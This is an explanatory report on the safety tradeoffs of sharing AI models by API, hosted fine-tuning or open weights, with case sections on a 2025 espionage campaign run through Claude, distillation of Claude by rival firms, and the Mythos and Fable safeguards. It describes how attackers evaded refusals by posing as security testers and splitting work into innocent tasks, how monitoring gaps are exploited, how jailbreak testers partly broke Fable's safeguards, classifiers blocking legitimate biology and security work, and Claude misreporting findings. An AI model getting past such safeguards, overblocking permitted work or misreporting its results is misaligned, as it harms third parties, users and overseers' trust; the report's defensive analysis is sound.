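# Sharing AI Models by API, Hosted Fine-Tuning or Open Weights: The Safety Tradeoffs

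## The ways of sharing a model and what each allows

An AI model is a computer program that its developer trains on large amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand. A company with a powerful model can let people query it over the internet, let them retrain it on the company's servers, or publish it as a file for anyone to download. Companies, researchers and governments have argued over this choice since 2019. The choice determines how much misuse the developer can see and stop, and what happens to the model's safeguards when other people use it. It also affects who can afford to build on the model, a pressing issue in lower-income countries (those the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income).

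### Weights, requests and fine-tuning

Today's language models are neural networks, large webs of simple calculating units. A weight is a number that records the strength of the connection between two units. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's output fits the training examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes the weights as the information that lets a model produce useful answers. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, stored in a file of several hundred gigabytes that anyone with enough disk space can copy.

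To answer a request, a computer turns the text into numbers and runs them through the network to get a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. A hosted model runs on the servers of the developer or a partner company, and requests reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), a channel through which other software can send requests. The developer usually runs more software around the model to check which account sent the request and keep a record. This software may also pass the request and the answer through a classifier (a separate model that flags or blocks harmful text). The user receives only the answer. Bengio and colleagues call the whole arrangement an AI system, of which the model is one part. A developer that publishes weights releases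 the model without the rest of the system.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might supply a few thousand transcripts of consultations, each paired with the note a doctor wrote afterwards. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the model more likely to produce notes of that kind. This costs far less than training a model from nothing, and developers use it to adapt models to minority languages or legal drafting. But it changes the same weights that store everything else the model has learned, so it can also change the model's tendency to decline harmful requests.

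### From GPT-2 to a gradient of release

The debate took its present shape in 2019 with GPT-2, an OpenAI model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI could not tell whether people would use it for phishing or disinformation, so it released the model in stages. It published a version with 124 million weights in February and larger ones over the next nine months, while it and outside partners looked for harm. When it published the largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse, although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that fine-tuned copies could write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned whether all the fanfare was warranted.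 For GPT-3, a much more capable model, OpenAI published no weights at launch and sold access through an API instead. OpenAI (2020) explained that the revenue would pay for its research, that few organisations could afford to run such a large model, and that an API made it easier to respond to misuse because the company could change access later. Outsiders cannot tell whether the safety or commercial reasons mattered more.

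Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, turned episodes like these into a scale. Irene Solaiman works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, and the scale has six levels:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the model
- gradual or staged release
- hosted access, through a simple interface such as a chat page
- cloud or API access
- downloadable, where the weights are public but other parts, such as the training data, may not be
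- fully open, where everything is public

The more openly a developer releases a model, the more outsiders can audit and study it, and the less power is concentrated in a few rich companies. The developer also has less control over harmful use. Solaiman argued that developers choose from a range of options, while much of the public debate had treated release as either "open" or "closed".

Staged release fits awkwardly in the list because it is a timetable, while the other levels are kinds of access. A staged release can pass through several of those levels. Stability AI planned to do that with its image model Stable Diffusion in 2022, starting with hosted access, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman also treats gating, the decision about who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. Bengio and colleagues use a later,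 seven-level version of the scale, in which fine-tuning through an API has its own level. That is an improvement, since a customer who can retrain a hosted model has more power over it than one who can only query it.

### Four modes, and the means the developer keeps

Developers mostly share powerful models in four ways. With vetted access, the developer hosts the model and checks users' identity and purpose before letting them use it. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 this way. It admitted only approved customers and reviewed each application they built before it could go live, asking how open-ended it was, who would use it and what the customer planned to do about misuse. General hosted access is open to almost anyone who signs up. Hosted fine-tuning lets customers submit training examples and then query the altered model, which stays on the provider's servers. With open weights, users get their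 own copy of the model's weights.

| | Vetted access | General hosted access | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the user can do** | Send requests, after a check of identity and purpose | Send requests through an app or API | Retrain a copy on the provider's servers and query it | Download, run, inspect, retrain and pass on the model |
| **Seeing use** | Yes, and the developer knows who is asking | Yes, but often with little knowledge of who is asking | Yes, including the training examples | Not by default |
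| **Blocking a request** | Yes | Yes | Yes, and training data too | No |
| **Banning a user** | Yes, and coming back means passing the check again | Yes, though the user may open another account | Yes | No |
| **Repairing a safeguard** | Yes, for all users at once | Yes, for all users at once | Yes around the model; altered copies may need separate repair | Only by publishing a new version, which users can ignore |
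| **Withdrawing the model** | Yes | Yes | Yes, altered copies included | No; download sites can remove it, but existing copies remain |

Shevlane calls the approach behind the hosted modes structured access. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it, the developer offers capabilities through an interface it controls so that it can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access.

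A provider's controls do not always work. Users can share their logins, as Solaiman notes, so a ban or an identity check can reach the wrong person. Reading a request also doesn't always reveal its purpose. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of searching software for security flaws, which defenders do routinely and attackers do too. A provider that reads such a request still has to guess which kind of user sent it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, acknowledges the hosted provider's advantage but adds that the provider still sees little of what customers finally do with the answers.

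Withdrawal is the most dependable of these means, but honest users lose the model too. OpenAI promises on its *Deprecations* page to give at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, or less if safety requires it. It also retires customers' fine-tuned copies, and has set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for those of GPT-4. Kapoor and colleagues point out that such retirements damage science because nobody can repeat an experiment on a model that no longer runs.

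The "no" entries for open weights also need qualifying. People can run a downloaded model on their own machines, on rented general-purpose servers, or through a company that specialises in hosting published models. Specialist hosts know which models they are running, so a developer could agree with them on some monitoring. The developer could also set conditions in the licence, though Kapoor and colleagues consider these hard to enforce and easy for a malicious user to ignore. One model can be available in several modes at once. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes weights and sells access through its own API, so a customer it bans from the API can still download the model.

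### Who can actually run published weights

The gradient described only what a developer makes available, so *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) revised it to consider whether people can use what is released. The paper divides this into three parts. Resourcing covers hardware and money. Technical usability covers interfaces, tools and the skill a user needs. Utility covers what someone gets out of the model once it runs, including whether it handles their language.

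Open weights can be free to download, but a clinic or small company can easily spend more running them than it would on an API. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion weights, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips if the user stores the weights at reduced precision, and 12 at the original precision with the longest inputs the model accepts. At the early-2025 price of about $25,000 a chip, that is $200,000 to $300,000 before the cost of servers, electricity and staff. For DeepSeek v3, the chips alone would have cost an estimated $256,000. DeepSeek's own API charged $1.10 for a million tokens of output, so the same money would have bought more than 230 billion tokens.

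Users who lack the hardware to run a large open model can rent chips by the hour, compress the model at some loss of quality, or choose a small one. For example, a reduced version of DeepSeek's R1 model with 8 billion weights ran on a personal computer. Users can also pay another company to host the open model. This is hosted access again, but with a choice of hosts, so competition holds prices down and no single company can cut everyone off.

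A model that is less open or more expensive can still be more useful to some people. Solaiman and colleagues list eight languages for Llama 3.1, none of African origin. They list dozens for DeepSeek v3, including Amharic, Swahili and Zulu. GPT-4, whose weights the public can't download, also covers Swahili. A Swahili speaker in early 2025 could therefore have found the closed GPT-4 more useful than the open Llama 3.1.

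The cost of hardware also holds back people with bad intentions. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from people modifying the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But they note that one such group can remove the safeguards and publish the result, and ordinary users then need only download the altered version.

### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

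A developer has two main ways to stop a model from helping with, for example, an attack on a company's network. The first is refusal training, which adjusts the model's weights so that it declines such requests. Any copy of the weights therefore includes the effects of this training. The second is to add system-level safeguards around the model, such as classifiers, usage monitoring and account bans. These rely on separate software and staff, so they stay with whoever runs the servers.

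A hosted service can stop a harmful request at several points. A classifier may block the request before the model processes it, the model may decline, or a second classifier may block the answer. If all three fail, an analyst reading the logs may notice a pattern some days later and close the account. On a downloaded copy, the only safeguard is the model's own refusal, because a user who wants harmful answers will not switch on a classifier even if the developer publishes one with the weights.

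In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using its hosted models. It argued that if the weights had been published, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with the company. The argument is sound within limits, but it comes from a company that sells hosted access, and closing the accounts did not stop the hackers from turning to other tools. OpenAI later published two open-weight models and acknowledged in the *gpt-oss model card* that it could neither add protections nor revoke access after release, and that businesses using the models might have to rebuild the safeguards that its API provides.

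The safety of an open-weight model depends almost entirely on what the developer does before release. Safety training continues to apply afterward, though a small number of harmful examples can undo it. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data also has lasting effects. Tse and colleagues recommend such filtering, so they slightly overstate the case when they call safety training the only mitigation that continues to apply after release. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted models are safe by default, since users have found ways past API safeguards. A fair comparison is therefore between open weights and hosting as it performs in practice.

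### Why nobody can take a release back

Once a developer has published a model's weights, strangers hold copies in places it doesn't know about. The developer can delete its own download page and ask sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to remove theirs. Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users. A determined user will still find a copy posted elsewhere. When Meta offered the first LLaMA model in early 2023, it tried to restrict access to the weights, but they soon spread beyond the people it had approved.

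Flaws are also harder to fix once a model's weights are public. If a host discovers that a certain phrasing gets past its model's refusals, it can change the service that evening for every user. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but the people it most needs to reach have a reason to keep the old one. Products that other companies have already built on the model also inherit its flaws.

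Tse and colleagues observe that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Waiting therefore has some value whenever the risks are unclear, because a few months of hosted use may reveal something about them and the developer can still publish the weights afterward. Testing before an open release also has to meet a higher standard, because people will keep finding new ways to fine-tune and combine models and will be able to use them on the published weights.

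Developers can also lose control of hosted weights through theft or a leak. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. The developer's lack of control over released weights also protects users' access to the model. A hospital or university that holds the weights can keep running the same version for years, even if the developer changes its prices, policies or owners.

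### Marginal risk

Much of the dispute over open weights is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. Suppose that criminals commit 1,000 online frauds a year with the tools they have. A developer publishes the weights of a new model, criminals use it in 400 frauds a year, and the yearly total rises to 1,030. The marginal risk of the release is 30 frauds a year, because the other 370 would have happened anyway by other means. If the developer had offered the same model only through a monitored API, the total might have risen to 1,010, in which case publishing the weights accounts for 20 of the 30.

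Blaming the release for all 400 frauds overstates its effect, because some of the risk already existed. Kapoor and colleagues wrote their 2024 paper largely to counter this mistake. They ask an analyst to name the threat, establish the existing risk and defences, show what risk open models add (the marginal risk), judge how easily society could defend against it, and state the uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. One of the seven had found that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens able to cause pandemics, but the same information was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues themselves judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, based on the models of early 2024. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because open image models let non-experts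 make pictures of a particular person and the safeguards were easy to remove.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss 30 frauds because they are only 3 per cent of the total. If ten developers release models in turn and each raises the latest total by 3 per cent, the country ends up with 1,344 frauds a year, and after 24 releases the original total has doubled. Each developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open release against the last one. OpenAI reasoned this way about GPT-2. In a survey, people gave text from the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and the company took the small difference as a reason to publish. OpenAI had itself published that smaller version three months earlier, and the version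 before that had scored 6.07.

A fixed baseline guards against this. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world that has only the technology of a fixed year, such as 2023, from comparisons with the most dangerous models already available, and recommends that developers state which they are using. However, the world without modern AI gets harder to estimate every year, and many companies have left themselves room to compare their models with those already available. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks refer, openly or by implication, to risk relative to their competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows it to relax its protections if a rival has released a comparably dangerous model with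 weaker ones, provided that the overall risk of severe harm does not rise meaningfully. To apply that rule, a company has to judge a rival model's abilities and safeguards from the outside. If it overrates the abilities or misses some of the safeguards, it lowers its own protections without good reason, and another company can then cite this to justify lowering its own.

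## Monitoring a hosted model: the 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, keeps their weights private and sells hosted access. In mid-September 2025 it detected suspicious activity in Claude Code, a product in which Claude writes and runs software with little supervision. Over the next ten days it traced an espionage campaign, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic described the case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company could see what the attackers were doing and close their accounts, which the developer of a downloaded model could not have done. But by then the attackers had broken into several organisations.

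### The campaign

The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Human operators chose the targets. A software framework they had built split each attack into small technical tasks for several instances of Claude, which looked for weaknesses in the target's systems, exploited them, and copied and sorted the data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per attack. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in.

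That percentage describes the attacks once they were running. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the hardest part was building the framework, which people had done. He thought the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. The operators also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

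Building a framework has since become less of an obstacle. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, notes that anyone can now download software that does much of what the 2025 framework did. It also describes state spies, criminals and lone individuals working in the same way.

### How a provider monitors use

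Monitoring begins with a log of requests, in which the provider's software can record each request's account, time, network address and text. Payment details connect the account to a card, and sometimes to other accounts.

Classifiers run during a conversation and can block it or flag it for later review. But they have to be extremely accurate to work alone. Suppose a provider handles 100 million requests a day, and 1,000 of them belong to attacks. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags one legitimate request in a thousand will raise 900 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones. If the provider blocked every flagged request, it would block more than 100 legitimate requests for every malicious one.

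Providers therefore also look for patterns over longer periods and across accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which would be unremarkable from one customer but is suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing can help link the accounts. In the espionage case, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the framework often sent several requests a second, far faster than a person could.

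Human analysts then work out what the flagged accounts are doing and who controls them. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to go through the data. They compared the attackers' infrastructure and behaviour with those of earlier Chinese operations, and found from the logs that the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and stopped for a Chinese holiday. Analysts also have to decide which cases are most urgent, and an attacker's skill is a poor guide. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched a year of real attacks to a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, and its results challenged the assumption that technically sophisticated attackers are the most dangerous.

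The last step is to act on what monitoring finds. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them during the ten days, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for hacking and began building tools to spot automated attacks earlier. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) also describes a system that combines automated detection with reports from users.

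### Preventing harm and ending it

Refusals, blocking classifiers and identity checks on new customers can stop harm before it happens. Bans and warnings come later. In the espionage case, the preventive measures failed at first. The operators claimed to work for a security company that was testing defences and gave Claude small tasks that each looked legitimate.

By the time Anthropic closed the accounts, the group had taken data from some of its targets, and there were signs that it had handed its access to other teams. A stolen password still works after the thief's Claude account is closed, and only the victim can change it, so the warnings to victims may have prevented more harm than the bans did.

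Criminals can also work faster than investigators. Anthropic's 2026 cases include suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, who went from first access to bulk theft at one software company within hours. The attackers also stole API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests sent with a stolen key appear to the provider to come from the customer who owns it.

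A late ban still interrupts the attacker's work, and what analysts learn from one case can help a classifier block the next. But a host can end misuse more reliably than it can prevent it, which matters most for irreversible harms.

### The dispute over the disclosure

Security specialists criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as the addresses of attacking computers, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that defenders could not tell whether they too had been victims. US and allied cyber agencies had recently published detailed indicators for another Chinese espionage campaign. A consultant quoted by The Stack called Anthropic's account "90% Flex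 10% Value".

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders already had ways to detect them. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had intervened and how reliable the results were.

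Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, and had chosen not to publish them. That helped those organizations, but a small company without an agreement still couldn't use the indicators to check its own network. The September 2026 report includes indicators for some operations, such as web addresses and the names of malicious programs, which partly answers the criticism.

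Anthropic also gave no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it ran before anyone noticed. Klein declined to disclose all the evidence pointing to China. Anthropic had a commercial interest in advising security teams to use AI for defence, since it sells AI that can do this.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they had private ones, and suspected that they wanted to be seen. Their motive is unknown, but her observation points to a gap in any provider's reports. Attackers who want to stay hidden have good reason to run a downloaded model, and those who do will not appear in the reports.

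### What the ban figures count

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier figures come from its August 2025 and January 2026 updates.

| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accounts banned** | 690,000 | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| **Appeals** | 35,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
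| **Bans overturned** | 1,000 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| **Overturned bans as a share of appeals** | 3% | 3% | 11% |

The eightfold rise in bans doesn't show that dangerous misuse grew as much. The August 2025 update described bans for breaking the usage policy, which covers harmful uses. The 2026 updates add bans for breaching the terms of service and for using Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Companies that secretly resell access open thousands of accounts and replace the ones they lose, so one organisation can receive many bans. More customers and stricter detection would also raise the total.

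This stricter enforcement appears to have led to some wrongful bans. Anthropic restored 42,000 accounts on appeal in six months, and other wrongly banned users may never have appealed.

Counts of whole operations are much smaller and easier to interpret. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes, among other cases, a fake dating agency run from Cambodia that targeted young men in Indonesia. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. Anthropic's September report covers seven kinds of harm, from hacking to weapons development, but presents its cases as the most notable, not as typical misuse.

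All these figures leave out undetected misuse. A rise in bans can result from better monitoring or more attacks, and without an independent estimate of the total, nobody can calculate what share a provider catches. Little outside evidence is available for comparison, since Bengio and colleagues also rely on companies' security analyses for their finding that attackers use AI in real operations. Providers could run mock attacks and publish how many their monitoring caught.

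### What a provider cannot see

The espionage group hid its purpose by dividing the work into innocent-looking parts. A China-based app studio hid a fraud in much the same way. Over two weeks in April 2026, it used Claude to run more than 4,700 false dating profiles, which talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot. The payments and the claim that every profile was a real person were in other parts of the app, so no single exchange revealed the scheme.

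The studio also used other companies' models to suggest replies and generate pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, along with websites and social media accounts. Each provider then sees only part of the operation, unless the providers share what they find.

Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their requests or the model's answers. A classifier can still check the text as it passes through, but analysts cannot go back to it later when a pattern emerges. Anthropic found that researchers linked to what it calls state actors of concern had abused this arrangement while using Claude for biology with possible military uses. It now argues that safe access in that field requires some data retention and identity checks.

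Cloud companies also sell access to Claude, and because they deal with the customer, they may hold account details that Anthropic lacks. Illicit resellers exploit this by spreading their traffic over Anthropic's own API and several cloud platforms. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant for copying Claude with unrelated customers' requests. Banning any one account made little difference because the reseller could replace it.

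### The cost to privacy

Each of these gaps would shrink if providers kept more data and knew more about their customers, but honest users would lose privacy. In one investigation, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, by scientists who were scrutinized mainly because of where they worked. In another case, Anthropic used the data attached to requests to trace accounts to particular researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek.

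Governments can also obtain stored conversations. Anthropic explains in its report on official data requests that a US agency can ask it to preserve a user's data for 90 days, and that national security laws let the government request the contents of conversations. The company reported receiving between 0 and 99 national security requests in 2024, because reporting rules allow only broad ranges.

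Hospitals and law firms have good reason to want their requests deleted, but a provider that deletes them loses evidence it might need later. If a customer runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the developer receives no data, so it has nothing to delete but also can't detect misuse.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor with only hosted access to a model can still copy some of its behaviour, without obtaining its weights, through a technique called distillation. The competitor sends a strong model many questions, saves the answers, and fine-tunes a weaker model on these pairs. Records of the strong model's step-by-step reasoning are especially useful because they show how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

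AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to rivals secretly doing this with Claude. The company does not sell Claude in China and accuses Chinese developers of getting access through resellers that use false identities and stolen payment cards. In February 2026 it accused three firms of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In its September report, it named seven firms and gave totals for five of them.

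| | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alibaba** | – | over 151 million, May–July |
| **Moonshot AI** | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May–July |
| **DeepSeek** | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| **MiniMax** | over 13 million | no total given |
| **Zhipu (Z.AI)** | – | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
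| **Xiaomi** | – | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

The seventh firm, SenseTime, had bought saved conversations from data vendors, according to Anthropic.

The Alibaba total also shows how provisional such counts are. Anthropic wrote to US senators about the company in June, as Freifeld reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. The September total is five times as high for a period that partly overlaps. Either the copying increased sharply over the summer or the first count missed much of it.

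Moonshot and DeepSeek also reportedly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented its answers as their own models' output, and saved exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days. One came from a user who had uploaded surveillance footage of a single person and whom Anthropic thought was likely affiliated with the Chinese military. Others contained working passwords from large Chinese companies. Analysts at Anthropic, an American company, therefore saw data that these customers had given to a Chinese service.

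Most responses to these accusations have come from outside the accused firms. TechInformed reported in February that none of the three firms then accused had commented publicly. Alibaba did not answer a request from the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* in June. The resulting article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress. Fortune (2026) also asked where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. But showing that distillation is common does not answer the charge about fake accounts and stolen cards.

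In July, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had made its progress independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said the accusation lacked evidence, and some praised the technical innovations in Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. Anthropic's September report supports part of the accusation. It describes large-scale copying by Moonshot, but mainly from the Opus models, which are less capable than Fable.

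Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's logs. The company also has an interest in making these accusations, since it competes with the accused firms and cites the copying as a reason to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The number of exchanges does not show how much a rival's model improved from them. Still, the reports are detailed and cover several firms over many months, and fake accounts on this scale would be hard to explain as ordinary use.

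Anthropic has responded by showing users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, training classifiers to recognise copying, and requiring the holders of suspicious accounts to prove their identity. These measures have had mixed results. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another group. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills after safeguards spoiled the results, then turned to an older Claude model and a model from another US company.

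DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu have all published model weights. If they release a model trained on Claude's answers, anyone can download it and use whatever abilities it gained, without the classifiers and monitoring that surround Claude. Some of a model's abilities can therefore reach open-weight models even if its own weights stay private, and the risk depends partly on how many people can query the original. Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public.

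## Limiting a model to vetted users: Claude Mythos and Fable

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was unusually good at breaking into software. In the weeks before the April 2026 announcement, the model found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

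Such a model can help people attack software as well as maintain it, so Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out a plan to give maintainers a head start. Eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations could use Mythos Preview from 7 April to search for security flaws in their own systems and in open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse). Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Simon Willison, a software developer who did not have access, thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

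### One model, two products

On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and safety tests, both have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. A company can divide its users like this only while it hosts the model, since anyone who obtained Fable's weights would also have Mythos.

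Fable's hacking safeguards work in two stages. A probe screens all traffic by reading the numbers the network produces as it works, and passes anything suspicious to a classifier. The results from the probe and the classifier together determine whether to block the conversation. If it is blocked, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Other classifiers do the same for biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and work on building the most advanced language models.

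At launch, Anthropic put the fallback rate at less than 5 per cent of sessions. That is an average over all users, most of whom have no reason to ask about these subjects. A virologist, or a security tester hired to attack companies' systems, would trigger the fallback far more often.

Opus 4.8 is much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, but not so much worse at finding them.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
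|---|---|---|
| **Reproducing a known flaw from a description** | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| **Crashing an up-to-date open-source program, with no hint of where to look** | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| **Turning known Firefox crashes into a working attack** | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The fallback therefore mostly withholds the ability to attack, and a defender who scans code with Opus 4.8 still has much of the ability to find flaws. The Firefox test, which produced the 88.4 per cent figure, left out some of the browser's usual defences, so a real attack would be harder. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ran Mythos 5 on simulated company networks. The institute judged that the model could attack small, weakly protected networks once inside, though nobody was defending the simulated ones.

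### Attempts to break the safeguards

Anthropic wanted the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, long enough for the company to notice and respond, but did not expect them to be unbreakable. It worried most about a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks most or all hacking tasks.

The UK institute made the most progress. Within a few hours its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. About two days later they could sometimes get Fable through several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it through a long one. They were still working on the jailbreak when Anthropic released the model.

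Fable did better in a test by one outside partner, which tried harmful single requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable complied with none. Together with the UK result, this suggests that the safeguards stop people who copy published techniques but not experts who can invent new ones.

Anthropic also reported that outside contestants, who were paid for successful jailbreaks, had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Most of that effort went into a public contest on Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar to Fable's. Contestants made about 100,000 attempts and completed two of the simpler tasks. In a smaller private contest on Fable itself, all 2,000 attempts failed. Contestants in both had no API access for automated attacks and, unlike a real attacker, could not go back a step after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could go back a step, and it completed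 5 per cent of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable, compared with more than half on Opus 4.8.

The safeguards don't always block a user at the first suspicious request. In another test, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts to build attacks on the engine that runs web programs in Chrome, but only after 27 turns on average. Anthropic therefore also retains all traffic on Fable and Mythos for 30 days. This includes business customers' traffic, which closes the zero-retention gap for these models.

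### Legitimate work that the classifiers blocked

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes. It prohibits some, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use", which includes the everyday work of professional security testers, because it cannot yet tell who is asking. It means to allow low-risk requests, such as scanning public systems, often, and harmless ones, such as debugging, always. But its classifiers block many low-risk requests and some harmless ones, because Anthropic set them to stop anything that does not look clearly safe.

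Biology users faced tighter restrictions, since Fable launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic narrowed the classifier in August, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Most of the earlier blocks had therefore affected requests that Anthropic later considered safe to answer, including questions about symptoms and laboratory results. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

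The broad blocks most hurt people who had legitimate needs but no special access. Anthropic defended the blocks by arguing that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months. That argument is reasonable for programmers but weaker for biologists, who got little from the early release.

### The export order of June 2026

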